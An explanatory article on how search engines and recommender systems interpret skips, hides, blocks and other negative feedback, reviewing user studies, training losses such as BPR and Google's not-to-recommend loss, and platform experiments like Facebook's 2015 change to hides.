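Joachims and colleagues turned this into a rule, "Click > Skip Above", which treats a clicked result as more relevant than every unclicked result above it. If someone clicks results 1, 3 and 5 on a page of seven, the rule produces three comparisons: 3 beats 2, 5 beats 2 and 5 beats 4. It produces none involving 6 or 7, which the searcher may not have seen. The comparisons also don't show whether 2 and 4 were good, just as a rejected answer in a reward model's training data may still be good.

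To test the rule, five judges ranked the summaries on each results page by how promising they looked, without knowing Google's order. The rule agreed with the judges in 81% of comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. The judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time, which is a realistic upper limit for any rule.

Position also affected clicks. The first result received far more clicks than the second, although the students looked at both about equally often. Google's first result might simply have been better, so the researchers recruited 22 more students and secretly reordered the results for some of them. One group saw the top two results swapped, and another saw the whole page reversed.

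In the swapped group, the judges preferred the result in second place in 36 cases. The students clicked only the first result in ten of these and only the second in seven. When the judges preferred the first result, the students clicked only the first in 15 cases and only the second in one. The students responded to relevance, but they also trusted Google's order. Clicking the top result is therefore weak evidence against the second, but skipping the top result to click a lower one is stronger evidence against the top result because it goes against that trust.

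The table shows how often four possible rules agreed with the judges.

| Rule | Google's order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| A clicked result beats unclicked ones above it | 81% | 83% |
| The last clicked result beats unclicked ones above it | 83% | 85% |
| A clicked result beats an unclicked one just below it | 84% | 70% |
| A later click beats an earlier one | 67% | 29% |

The third rule's highest score, with Google's order, is misleading. Google usually puts the better result first, so someone who always clicked the top result would score 62% on this rule. The reversed column comes from very few students, and the 29% has a margin of error of almost 28 points.

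The 81% figure also depends on the task. Judges could rank the results because each question had an answer, but a feed has no such answer to help a stranger judge which posts someone would enjoy. Many video apps also show one item at a time, so no item appears above another.

### Searches without a click

A searcher who clicks nothing may still have found what they wanted. For example, someone who looks up tomorrow's weather can read the forecast at the top of the results and close the tab. Search researchers call this good abandonment, even though the searcher may appear to have rejected the whole page.

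The Cornell students averaged 0.80 clicks per query when the results were in Google's order, so at least a fifth of their queries led to no click. When the order was reversed, the average fell to 0.64. The drop suggests that poor results made some students give up on a page. But some questions, such as the date of New York's presidential primaries, had answers short enough to fit in a result's summary, so we can't tell from click counts alone whether a student gave up or had already read the answer.

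A searcher's next action can help explain a search without a click. In a later article, *Evaluating the accuracy of implicit feedback from clicks and query reformulations*, the same team found that preferences inferred from clicks were also reasonably accurate across a series of reworded queries. Someone who clicks nothing and then rewords the query probably didn't find the answer, but someone who stops searching may have found it or given up. A search engine that counted every search without a click as a failure would penalize pages whose summaries answer the question.

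### Why listeners skip music

There is less direct evidence about skipped songs. *Why People Skip Music?* (2023) tries to infer the reasons from listening records, without asking the listeners. It notes that people may skip a song they like because they recently heard it elsewhere. *Negative Feedback for Music Personalization* (2024) adds the case of a listener who gives a song a thumbs up and later skips it because the service plays it too often. Both signals are accurate in that case, because the listener likes the song but doesn't want to hear it now.

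*Why Context Matters* (Hausberger, Parada-Cabaleiro and Schedl, 2025) also found that people prefer different music in different situations. *The Music Streaming Sessions Dataset* (2019), which analysed Spotify logs, found that listeners skip more than a small share of the songs they select themselves, and suggests that people who sit back and let the music play are less likely to skip. If so, a song that plays to the end in the background may have had little attention, and a service shouldn't count it as a favourite.

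In 2014, most music services limited listeners without a premium subscription to about six skips an hour, according to Music Machinery's *the skip* (2014), a blog post about Spotify data. A listener with one skip left might sit through a mediocre song in case a worse one came next. A skip from that listener would be stronger evidence of dislike than one from a subscriber with unlimited skips.

The survey in *Do the shuffle* came close to measuring how often people skip music they already like. Respondents used shuffle to pick two tracks at random from their own music. Of the 322 who answered a question about skipping, 44 had skipped at least one track, including five who skipped both. People usually choose the music in their own collections, so general dislike is unlikely to explain most of these skips. But the respondents were mainly young women and people living in or from the UK, so the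 percentage who skipped a track (14%) may be different among other listeners.

### Skipping to teach the system

Listeners may also skip because they know the software is learning from them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions, and the player picked songs at random whatever the listener did.

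The researchers told a random half of the participants that an algorithm would learn their taste and recommend songs at the end. They told the others that the study was about the general population's musical preferences. Since the player treated everyone alike, any consistent difference between the groups came from what they had been led to expect.

Participants who expected recommendations skipped an average of 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. They also liked or disliked 3.6 more songs and spent less time on each one. Cen and colleagues think these participants moved through songs quickly to give the algorithm more feedback. The promise of recommendations may instead have made them pay closer attention to the music, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the average number of skips.

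It also can't show whether the extra skips fell on songs that people liked, which affects how a system should interpret a skip. For the ordinary listener in the previous section, a skip raised the probability of dislike from 40% to 64%. If that listener skipped 50% of the songs they liked and 90% of those they disliked because they wanted to teach the system, a skip would raise the probability only to about 55%.

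Before the second session, the researchers also varied what they told people about the algorithm. One group was told that it would give more weight to likes and dislikes, another that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest were told neither. The first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs and the second 6.4. The number of fast skips didn't differ significantly. So the absence of a dislike may partly reflect which signals a user believes the algorithm uses.

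Participants in experiments sometimes do what they think the researchers want. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't fully explain their results, because the listening-time group's instructions never mentioned the like and dislike buttons, yet that group used them less than people who received no information. The researchers are less sure how far the results apply outside the laboratory, since real services rarely tell users which signals the algorithm uses.

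After the experiment, the researchers asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. About 47% described doing so, but this figure is unreliable. The question included examples of both behaviours, which may have prompted people to agree. ChatGPT then classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share it counted as strategic varied between sessions with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

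The answers are more useful as examples of how a reaction can differ from a person's opinion. One person sometimes withheld a thumbs up from a song they liked because they didn't want a feed full of similar artists. Another hated a Blink-182 song in the study but gave it a thumbs up, hoping to hear more punk. A third said that on YouTube they clicked "like" on things they disliked and "dislike" on things they liked, to stop the site from pigeonholing them. A system that took these reactions literally would misjudge each person's opinion of the item, though it might still recommend the right kind of music to the second.

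### Steering a video feed

Li and colleagues interviewed 34 people, of whom 21 had pressed "not interested" and 20 had deliberately ignored or swiped past posts to influence the feed. Twelve had stopped using an app or switched to another for a similar reason. Only three had reported a post or user, and two had blocked someone.

People who pressed "not interested" didn't always dislike the subject. Several interviewees used the button because their feed had become repetitive, and one thought that marking many similar posts might bring up more niche content. Another liked fashion but rejected fashion posts that didn't suit her taste. A system that responded by removing all fashion posts would infer too much from those rejections.

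Other people disliked a post but chose not to press the "not interested" button. One worried that if many users pressed it, the post might not reach those who needed it, so she swiped past. Another saved the button for posts she "deeply detested". Not pressing the button can therefore reflect consideration for others or a high threshold for complaining.

People also tried to change what they were shown by staying away from an app or searching for something else. After one man watched a couple of videos about OpenAI, his feed filled with material about AI, so he stayed away for a while and found less of it when he came back. A woman who felt overwhelmed by one kind of content searched for a new topic, mainly to push the old content out, but her search would appear in a log as interest in the new topic.

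The choice of signal depended on what people wanted to change. Li and colleagues counted each combination of behaviour and purpose once per person. When people wanted to reduce inappropriate content, 10 of the 12 combinations involved an explicit signal such as "not interested". When they wanted more variety, 24 of the 29 involved an indirect signal, most often a new search. Treating a skip as a weaker "not interested" could therefore be a mistake, because the user may want a change of subject and have no complaint about the post.

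Li and colleagues open their paper with a fictional user who skips videos she normally enjoys to get something different. However, they don't list this among the behaviours their interviewees reported, so the answers Cen and colleagues collected are better evidence that people hide their enjoyment.

Neither study shows how common these habits are. In the interviews, 25 of the 34 people were aged 18 to 25, and the researchers acknowledge that their recruitment may have favoured engaged and educated users. The counts also depend on what people happened to mention in a conversation of 40 to 60 minutes. People can remember swiping past a video on purpose, but not their reasons for hundreds of swipes, so interviews can't establish what share of skips are deliberate.

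### Blocking people

A block is a stronger act than a skip, but it can have even less to do with content. In *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2024) ran two field experiments on how politics affects blocking. For the first, they created ten realistic accounts, half supporting the Democratic Party and half the Republican Party, that reposted news from outlets matching their politics. In December 2020, these accounts followed 2,010 Twitter users, and the researchers recorded who blocked them.

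One experiment randomly assigned users to be followed by an account from their own party or the opposing party. Users were about 12 times as likely to block an account from the opposing party. The difference was 5.7 percentage points, which implies blocking rates of roughly 0.5% for the user's own party and 6% for the other. Most users therefore didn't block the account, whichever party it was from, so a system shouldn't treat the absence of a block as approval.

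The second experiment, in 2022, added politically neutral accounts. Users blocked accounts from the opposing party about four times as often as neutral ones (roughly 9% versus 2%). They blocked accounts from their own party about as often as neutral ones, which suggests the effect came from aversion to the other party. The paper reports a sample of 2,003 users, but its statistical tests imply about 4,000 observations.

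These results show how a recommender could misread a block. In the first experiment, the researchers chose people who had recently posted election hashtags. These people were clearly interested in politics, but the accounts they blocked also posted about politics. A system that treated a block as dislike of the account's usual subject would infer that these users wanted less political news. Lowering the ranking of the opposing party's views instead would better match what they had reacted to, but the system would still have to guess whether they objected to the views, the tone or being followed by a stranger.

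People seem to have blocked accounts for what they posted as well as for their party. In the first experiment, Democrats were about 26 times as likely to block a Republican account as a Democratic one, whereas Republicans were only about three times as likely to block a Democratic account as a Republican one. The Republican accounts had reposted material that scored lower for quality and higher for toxic language. Martel and colleagues then showed 606 Twitter users a profile with no information about its posts and asked how they would respond if it followed them. They were still about three times as likely to block the opposing party's profile as a neutral one, but the gap between Democrats and Republicans was no longer significant.

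The researchers also asked people for their main reason for blocking. Across this survey and a nearly identical one, 96 of 1,240 participants chose to block the account. The most common reason, which 27% selected from a list of nine, was wanting never to see the account's posts. Only 5% mainly wanted to stop the account from seeing their own posts. Martel and colleagues conclude that people block chiefly to curate their feeds, not because of political identity as such.

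The evidence for that conclusion is limited. With 96 people, the 27% could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 36%, and most participants picked some other reason. The profiles also gave no information about the accounts' posts, so people who said they didn't want to see the content were guessing at it, mainly from the political label. That makes identity and content hard to separate, even for the person doing the blocking. People may also be more willing to say that they dislike someone's posts than to admit that they dislike the person's politics.

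In another survey, the researchers asked 3,057 people what kinds of content would make them mute, block or unfollow an account. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say they would block people for posting false, nasty or racist content, while Republicans were more likely to say so about content they considered "woke" or that questioned the existence of God. Overall, participants were more willing to block someone for praising the other party than for criticizing their own. A block can thus express a moral or political judgement about a person, which is a poor guide to the hobbies or music the blocker enjoys.

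Muting and blocking also serve different purposes. At the time of the experiments, a block on Twitter stopped the other account from following the user, contacting them or seeing their posts. A mute only hides the other person's posts, so it does little for someone who is afraid of being watched. Someone who chooses a mute over a block is probably bothered by what they see, though the problem may be how often a relative posts rather than the subject of the posts.

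Safety may be a more common motive than these surveys suggest. The accounts in them belonged to strangers with no history of abuse, and Martel and colleagues caution that people may block other kinds of accounts to protect themselves from harassment. Some users rely on blocklists, shared lists of accounts that they can block all at once. A person who uses one may never have seen a post from most of the accounts on it, so those blocks contain almost no information about the person's taste.

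A block on a harasser is weak evidence about which topics the user wants to avoid, as in the earlier cycling example, but a platform could use it to look for other accounts run by the harasser or involved in the same abuse. Martel and colleagues recommend that companies regularly ask users why they block accounts. They suggest that an account people often block for trolling might deserve wider restrictions than one they block for posting the same thing too often.

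## Training methods and their offline tests

Engineers choose the formula that determines how a skip or a block changes what a recommender shows. They have to decide how much each act of avoidance counts and which other items it counts against, even where interviews and experiments haven't settled the answer. Researchers mostly compare these formulas in offline tests, which check a model's predictions against logged behaviour without live users.

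### Everything unchosen as a weak negative

Early methods worked without any avoidance signals. Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, had records of what people bought or watched but little evidence of what they disliked. They turned each record into a preference p, which is 1 if the user has chosen the item and 0 if not, and a confidence c, which rises with the amount of use r:

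c = 1 + α·r

Their model, a form of weighted matrix factorisation, represents each user and each item by a list of numbers, or vector. Multiplying a user's vector x by an item's vector y gives the predicted preference. Training makes the following error as small as possible over every pair of user and item, with an extra term that keeps the numbers small:

Σ c·(p − x·y)²

If α is 40, a programme someone watched twice has a confidence of 81, and one they never watched has a confidence of 1. The method therefore treats an unwatched programme as weak evidence of dislike. But it gives a programme the viewer turned down the same weight as one they have never heard of.

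In 2009, Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues proposed in *BPR* that a model should learn from pairs of items. Each pair sets an item i that the user chose against an item j that they did not, and training minimises

−log σ(sᵢ − sⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here s is the model's score for an item, and σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) has the same form as the probability a reward model assigns to someone preferring one answer to another. The person comparing two answers has read both, but in pairwise ranking, as *Debiased Explainable Pairwise Ranking from Implicit Feedback* (2021) describes it, j can be any item the user has not interacted with, including items that never appeared on their screen. The "Click > Skip Above" rule for search results avoids most comparisons with items the user never saw.

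Engineers can also look for evidence before they label an unchosen item as negative. Rajpal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Before Sampling*, used records of 10,000 customer-support conversations with businesses, covering nine products. The records included whether customers who received an offer bought the product within 30 days. The method searches for simple rules, such as a low account balance combined with small direct deposits, that describe customers who bought a product less often than usual. It keeps a rule only if enough customers fit it and the lower purchase rate is statistically credible, specific to that product, and not already explained by a simpler rule. It then applies the rule to customers who never received an offer.

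Rajpal and colleagues checked the selected negatives against offers held back from training and found that 94.9% were correct. That check counts a negative as correct if the customer didn't buy, but a customer with a low balance may want a product they can't afford. Training on the selected negatives instead of randomly chosen ones also raised a standard measure of how well a model finds buyers by 12.5%.

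### Training against avoided items

Once a log contains dislikes or skips, engineers can train a model directly to keep the avoided items out. At Google, Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, did this for the stage of a short-video service that picks hundreds of candidates from a huge catalogue. Their model gives each item a score z, which it calculates by multiplying a vector for the user's current state by a vector for the item. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

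pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

For an item the user liked, the usual training loss is −log pᵢ, which falls as the model becomes more likely to recommend the item. For an item the user avoided, the desired outcome is that the model does not recommend it, which has a probability of 1 − pᵢ. Taking the negative logarithm of that probability gives the "not-to-recommend" loss:

−log(1 − pᵢ)

The full loss adds the two kinds together, with a weight r for each liked item and w for each avoided one:

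L = −Σ r·log p − Σ w·log(1 − p)

The first sum covers the liked items and the second the avoided ones. Engineers can give a skip a smaller w than a dislike.

The effect of the new loss depends on its gradient, the rate at which it changes with each score. pᵢ changes with the avoided item's score at a rate of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the loss changes with pᵢ at a rate of 1/(1 − pᵢ). The gradient for that score is the product of the two rates, pᵢ, so training lowers the score in proportion to how likely the model was to recommend the item. For any other item j, the gradient is −pᵢpⱼ/(1 − pᵢ), so training raises its score a little.

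Suppose a catalogue has three videos and the user dislikes the cooking one. One training step of size 1, applied directly to the scores, has the following effect:

| Video | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking (disliked) | 20% | −0.200 | 15.5% |
| Jazz | 50% | +0.125 | 53.8% |
| Cycling | 30% | +0.075 | 30.7% |

Wang and colleagues chose the not-to-recommend loss because its slope with respect to p, 1/(1 − p), approaches 1 as p approaches zero. A simpler method would keep the usual loss and give disliked items a negative weight, so that training minimises log pᵢ, but the slope of log p is 1/p, which grows without limit. This method would push the cooking video's score down by 1 − pᵢ, or 0.8, and the push would grow as the video became less likely to appear. At a probability of 0.1%, the push would be 0.999, compared with 0.001 under the not-to-recommend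 loss, so training would keep pushing hardest against videos the model would almost never recommend.

In the real model the scores can't move independently, because they all depend on the same user vector. Lowering the score of one cooking video moves that vector away from the video's own, which also lowers the scores of other videos with similar vectors. A dislike therefore affects similar items, as users often expect, but so does a skip by someone who already knew the recipe.

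To measure how strongly the model responded to a dislike, the researchers ran 2,000 simulations of a user watching a series of recommended videos. Each simulation had two versions. The user watched the 50th video for a long time in both, but pressed dislike in only one. Without any data on dislikes, the model recommended the same videos in both versions. When it received dislikes only as part of the user's history, a dislike reduced the share of recommendations from the same topic by 22.7%. When training also used the new loss, that share fell by 60.8%, and the share from the same creator fell by 64.1%.

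These figures show that the model responds to a dislike, but because simulated users have no opinions, we can't tell from the test whether 60.8% is too much or too little. The new loss also reduced dislikes in a live experiment on the service, which is better evidence that real users benefited.

### Avoidance as part of the user's history

Other methods use avoidance mainly to describe the user. *Beyond Positive Signals*, from the Chinese company Tencent, keeps the length of a user's history fixed, at 100 entries for two of its datasets, and fills half of it with recent skips and other signs of low interest in place of older positive actions. The simplest version represents each entry by adding three vectors:

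entry = item + polarity + position

The polarity vector marks each entry as positive or negative and is the same for every skip. A refined version adjusts each entry according to the item the model is scoring, so a skipped cooking video can affect a prediction about cooking more than a prediction about cycling.

The researchers tested five model designs on two datasets from the video app Kuaishou and one from Tencent's advertising business. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table shows the results for a Transformer, a standard design for processing sequences.

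| Dataset | Positive history only | Skips added, simple version | Skips added, refined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec (videos) | 0.845 | 0.872 | 0.881 |
| KuaiRand (videos) | 0.611 | 0.665 | 0.670 |
| TAAC-2025 (advertisements) | 0.739 | 0.751 | 0.757 |

The refined version improved AUC in all 15 combinations of design and dataset, by 1.9% to 9.6%. Most of the gain came from simply including the skips. The labels also mattered, since marking entries as positive or negative at random gave worse predictions than leaving the skips out. On KuaiRec, processing likes and skips separately and combining them at the end gave an AUC of 0.854, compared with 0.880 for a single sequence in time order. The order seems to carry information, for example when someone skips one video and then chooses a related one.

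Skips can improve a model's predictions even when they don't express dislike. On KuaiRec, an example counts as positive if the user watched for at least twice the video's length, so a video watched once to the end counts as negative. AUC also compares examples from different users, so a model can raise its score by detecting which users skip nearly everything, regardless of their taste.

Ivanova, Frolov and Vasilev (2025), in *Benefiting from Negative yet Informative Feedback by Contrasting Opposing Sequential Patterns*, kept the two histories apart. One part of their model learns to predict the next item a user will like from earlier liked items, and another does the same for disliked items. A third, contrastive loss pushes the prediction î towards the next liked item i and away from the user's disliked items j:

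−log [ e^(f(î, i)) / (e^(f(î, i)) + Σ e^(f(î, j))) ]

where f measures how similar two vectors are. When the model makes recommendations, it looks only at the liked history. Dislikes still have an influence, because both parts of the model share the same item vectors.

The researchers measured how often a model's top ten recommendations included the next item a user rated, separately for items the user liked and disliked. SASRec, a widely used sequence model, provided the baselines. The table gives the results for Amazon reviews of toys and games. Its right-hand column is calculated from the differences the paper reports.

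| Model | Top ten included an item the user then liked | Top ten included an item the user then disliked |
|---|---|---|
| SASRec, trained on the whole history | 12.8% | 17.0% |
| SASRec, trained on liked items only | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| New model | 11.1% | 6.9% |

In the first row, a model that treated every review, including negative ones, as a sign of interest was better at finding toys that people went on to dislike than toys they went on to like. Leaving the disliked items out of training removed most of the problem but lost some hits on liked items. The new model recovered some of those hits, but it also found slightly more disliked items. It found 2% to 3% more of the liked items than the best baseline on two sets of MovieLens film ratings, and about 1% fewer on data from the streaming service Kion.

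Ivanova and colleagues classed ratings below a dataset's median as negative. The median toy rating was five stars, so a four-star review counted as a dislike. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) used a stricter limit of two stars. It had a language model write a summary of each user's tastes, including dislikes. Only the model given these dislikes consistently recommended less of a genre when the summary listed that genre as disliked. A user could also read and correct such a summary, which is impossible with a vector.

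### Learning what a signal means for each user

The same act can mean different things from different people, such as a skip from a listener who skips most songs and a skip from one who rarely does. In *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) developed a way to infer what each person's reactions mean. They assume that each user expresses satisfaction, dissatisfaction and indifference the same way for all content, and that users are indifferent to most randomly chosen items.

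The method tries to guess from a reaction which item the user saw. Suppose a service shows someone ten videos equally often. They share the one they love, press dislike on the one they hate and scroll past the other eight. Before any reaction, each video has a 10% chance of being the one on the screen. A scroll raises the chance for each of the eight only to 12.5%, while a share raises the chance for the loved video to 100%. The method treats a reaction as meaningful if it more than doubles the probability of the item that the user saw:

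P(item | reaction, user) > 2 × P(item | user)

The factor of two follows from the assumption about indifference. Learning that a user was indifferent can multiply an item's probability by at most one divided by the overall share of indifference. That limit is below two if the share is above one half.

This test can't distinguish love from hate, because a dislike identifies the hated video just as well as a share identifies the loved one. Engineers therefore have to specify one signal that nobody gives to an item they enjoy, such as a dislike. Meaningful reactions then count as +1, except for this signal, which counts as −1/q, where q is the share of bad experiences that lead to it. If half of bad experiences lead to a dislike, each dislike counts as −2. The other half wrongly count as +1, but the average across bad experiences is −0.5, so the system still learns to avoid such items. If each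 dislike counted only as −1, the average would be 0.

Maghakian and colleagues tested the method on logs from an image service with hundreds of millions of users. A version that allowed only two states, satisfied or not, produced 34% more dislikes than the service's hand-built formula (95% confidence interval 14% to 56%). It treated dislikes as success because they were rare and informative. In a simulation from an earlier workshop paper, *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*, the two-state version swung between satisfying and annoying its users for the same reason.

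The three-state version did about as well as the hand-built formula. Its estimated number of dislikes was 7% higher, but the interval ran from 25% lower to 27% higher. Its advantage is that engineers don't have to design and retune the weights. In a separate comparison, dislikes were 0.92 times a reference level under this version and 1.31 times that level under a system that learned only from clicks.

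The result depends on which signal engineers treat as negative. A simulation based on Facebook posts by five news organisations used the angry reaction, but readers may press it because the news is infuriating, even if they are glad to have read the article. The assumption that people react to all content in the same way is also doubtful, since one interviewee used "not interested" only for posts she detested. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) later proved that algorithms of this kind can approach the best available policy, but the proof also needs assumptions about how reactions relate to satisfaction.

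### Predicting the next dislike

A system could instead try to predict and remove what a user will reject. The simplest rule blocks every category in which the user has disliked something. *CoNRec*, a model from Alibaba, is meant to replace such rules, which suppress too much. The CoNRec paper gives the example of a shopper who dislikes bulky footwear and wired headphones. Blocking all footwear and audio equipment would also hide products this shopper might buy.

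However, future dislikes are a poor guide to a user's main aversions. In data from Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, the researchers found that the next product a user marked "not interested" belonged to their main disliked category only 7% of the time, and to one of their top four disliked categories 17% of the time. They attribute this to the existing filter, which tends to remove products a user has repeatedly rejected, so the next dislike has to come from the products that remain. Some dislikes may also be reactions to a price or a misleading photo and have little to do with category, and the log isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

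Counting all dislikes over the following seven days raised coverage of the main category to 18% and of the top four to 48%. Adding products that the same people tended to reject raised these figures to 25% and 64%. The model therefore trains on this wider set. It earns a reward when its prediction resembles a product the user later disliked, and loses some of it if the prediction also resembles a product the user later responded to positively.

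Adding the user's positive history to an earlier model's input, alongside their dislikes, made it 45% less successful at predicting the next dislike. This seems to contradict *Beyond Positive Signals*, which found that mixing the two helps. But on Taobao the positive history was usually at least five times as long as the negative one, and most of the model's attention went to the longer list, whereas the Tencent researchers gave the two histories equal space. *CoNRec* avoided the loss by introducing the positive history only in the last stage of training.

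The gains were much larger on the easier test. When the model had to pick the one disliked product out of 20 that the user saw that day, it was right 69.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the best earlier model and 5% for guessing. When it had to list 20 products from the whole catalogue, the list contained the next disliked product 3.3% of the time, up from 3.0%. For any dislike within seven days, the figure was 4.4%, up from 3.9%. A filter's task would be closer to the easier test, since it only has to check products that the ranking system has already selected. The researchers had not yet deployed such a filter.

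None of this explains why someone rejects an item that the system ranked near the top. In *When Top-ranked Recommendations Fail*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected about 1,000 cases from Tencent News's video service in which users had stated their reasons. They sorted the reasons into three groups: unpleasant events, vulgarity or conflicting values; boring content; and disturbing images. In one case, the system recommended an outdoor barbecue video to a 36-year-old woman who liked food videos and animals. The video showed people barbecuing rabbits, so showing her fewer food videos would not have addressed her objection.

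The researchers trained a vision-language model to predict and explain such reactions. It found 81% of the videos that had drawn explicit complaints, compared with 63% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but 29% of the videos it flagged were false alarms, compared with about 11% for GPT-4o. The trained model chose the right group of reasons 65% of the time, compared with 57% for GPT-4o.

Predicting fast skips was much harder. Chen and colleagues counted a view as negative if the user watched less than 30% of the video. Their system, which also used a profile of the user, was right 61.2% of the time, the best result of any model they tested. But the published scores imply that users skipped only about 30% of the test videos, so a program that always predicted "no skip" would have been right about 70% of the time, though it would have found none of the skips, and their system found 78%. Users did not skip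 about 60% of the videos the system predicted they would skip. Viewers hadn't given reasons for skipping, so most of the reasons the system learned from were GPT-4o's guesses, which people then checked.

In a trial on Tencent News, filtering with this system reduced the share of fast skips from 23.7% to 14.3% and dislikes from 0.61% to 0.35%. The paper describes the participants only as selected users and mentions no random assignment, so other differences between the groups or periods may explain part of the change. The drop in skips also doesn't show how many of the removed videos people would have enjoyed.

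### Limiting the share of unwanted items

The methods so far are designed to reduce unwanted recommendations, but they don't guarantee any particular level. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* adds a guarantee by removing items that score below a threshold λ. It sets λ with a technique from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) so that, on average, users flag at most a target share t of what they see.

The platform first sets aside n past cases. For each possible threshold, it calculates R(λ), the average share of the recommended items that users flagged in those cases. It then chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies

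n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ t

The extra 1/(n + 1) allows for a new user who flags everything. With a target of 5% and 999 past cases, the average share in those cases can be at most about 4.9%, and with only 19 cases it must be zero. The expected share for a new user is then at most t, however poor the underlying recommender is.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the conditions for this guarantee. The new case must be exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that all orderings of the cases are equally likely. A change in users' tastes or in the ranking model can break this condition. The loss must also lie between 0 and 1, never rise as the threshold rises, and satisfy a minor technical condition on jumps.

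Removing items can increase the share of unwanted ones, although *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* argues that it can't. In the paper's example, the ranking system scores one video 5 and three others 1. If the user dislikes only the first, a quarter of the list is unwanted. Raising the threshold to 2 removes the three good videos and leaves a list that is entirely unwanted. A footnote gives a remedy for similar problems, using the highest share found at the current threshold or any above it. This restores the guarantee but makes the filter more cautious. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the theory to losses that can rise and fall, if the procedure for choosing the threshold is stable enough.

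Strict targets can leave a user with very few recommendations, so the researchers filled the gaps with videos the user had already watched and not flagged. This weakened the guarantee at first, because people sometimes flagged a video only on the second viewing. Excluding videos with no watch time on the first viewing fixed the problem in tests on 5,657 Kuaishou users and about 118,000 videos, where users flagged no more of the recommended videos than each target allowed. The refilled lists ranked videos better than the shortened lists but worse than unfiltered ones, and users would see more repeats.

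The guarantee covers only what people flag, and they rarely flag anything. In the original sample of 27,000 Kuaishou users, about 29% pressed "Do not recommend" or "Report" at least once in a month. The researchers counted how often the 7,601 users who remained after further filtering did so:

| Share of watched videos that the user flagged | Users |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.1% | 60.1% |
| 0.1% to 0.3% | 25.1% |
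| 0.3% to 1% | 10.9% |
| 1% or more | 3.9% |

These percentages leave out the roughly 71% of users who never flagged anything, so flagging is even rarer than the table suggests. In the equation Y = Y* × T, the method limits Y, the recorded complaints, but does not measure Y*, the dislike behind them, so a user who hates half their feed but never flags anything adds nothing to the measured risk.

The guarantee is also an average across users, so a 5% target would hold even if nine users in ten flagged nothing and the tenth flagged half of what they saw. The single threshold depended most on frequent flaggers, so the filter removed more than necessary for people who flagged little. Two recommenders that learned from flags as well as positive actions had to replace more videos to reach the same target than two that ignored flags, probably because there were too few flags to learn from.

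### What the logs leave out

An offline test can compare a prediction with a reaction only if the earlier system showed the item. Suppose a listener would enjoy six of ten jazz songs, but the old system played one, the listener skipped it, and the system stopped playing jazz. On the resulting log, a new model that never recommends jazz makes no mistakes. A better model that recommends the other nine songs gets no credit for the six the listener would have enjoyed, and many tests would count all nine as misses. Offline tests can therefore favour models that, like the old system, infer too much from a skip.

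More data of the same kind doesn't correct selection bias. Taobao's seven-day window captures more of a user's dislikes, but only among products that Taobao's filter let through. Rajpal and colleagues could check their rules only on customers who had received an offer, and these customers may differ from those who hadn't.

Showing some items at random supplies some of the missing data. KuaiRand includes videos that Kuaishou showed at random, so its log contains reactions to videos that the usual ranking system might never have chosen. A platform can run a similar test after a block without overriding it. For example, if someone blocked an abusive cyclist, the platform can show them other people's posts about cycling to learn whether the block had anything to do with cycling.

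## Platform records and live experiments

Platforms run a new model for a random share of users and compare those users with the rest to see how people react to recommendations the old system would not have made. Platforms' records also cover enough people to detect when one group uses a button differently from everyone else.

### Facebook's heavy hiders

By 2015, Facebook's data scientists knew that about 5% of users did 85% of the hiding in its news feed. These figures imply that the average person in this group hid more than 100 times as many posts as the average person outside it. Business Insider's *Facebook had to change its newsfeed because some people were using it like email*, drawing on a Slate article, reports that some of these heavy users of the hide option hid nearly every post they saw, even posts they had liked or commented on, because they treated the feed like an email inbox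 and hid posts to mark them as read.

Facebook's ranking system normally treated a hide as a request for fewer posts of that kind. Will Oremus wrote in Slate, in a passage that the blog knight76 reproduces, that the system did not model each user's behaviour individually and gave everyone's likes the same value. Giving everyone's hides the same weight can misrank posts for someone who hides a lot. In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1 and a hide −20. A heavy hider reads nearly everything a close friend posts, liking 30% of it and hiding 90%, but scrolls past most of a shop's posts, liking 1% and hiding 40%. The friend's next post scores 0.30 − 18 = −17.7 and the shop's scores 0.01 − 8 = −7.99, so the shop's post ranks higher. If this user's hides have a weight of only −0.2, the scores become 0.12 and −0.07, and the friend's post ranks higher.

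Facebook made a correction of this kind in July 2015. In *A Better Understanding of "Hide"*, Tas and Wang announced that hides would count for less when they came from the small group of people who hid a very large number of posts. For most people, who hide posts only occasionally, a hide remained a strong negative signal. The heavy hiders began to see more posts from their friends and the pages they followed. Tas and Wang expected the total number of hides to rise because these people would hide many of the extra posts too, so the correction would have looked like a failure in an experiment that measured success by the number of hides.

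Heavy hiders could also affect other people's feeds. If Facebook trained a model to predict hides and gave every hide equal weight, 85% of the hides in its training data would come from 5% of users. The model would then learn a lot about what heavy hiders read and much less about what other people dislike.

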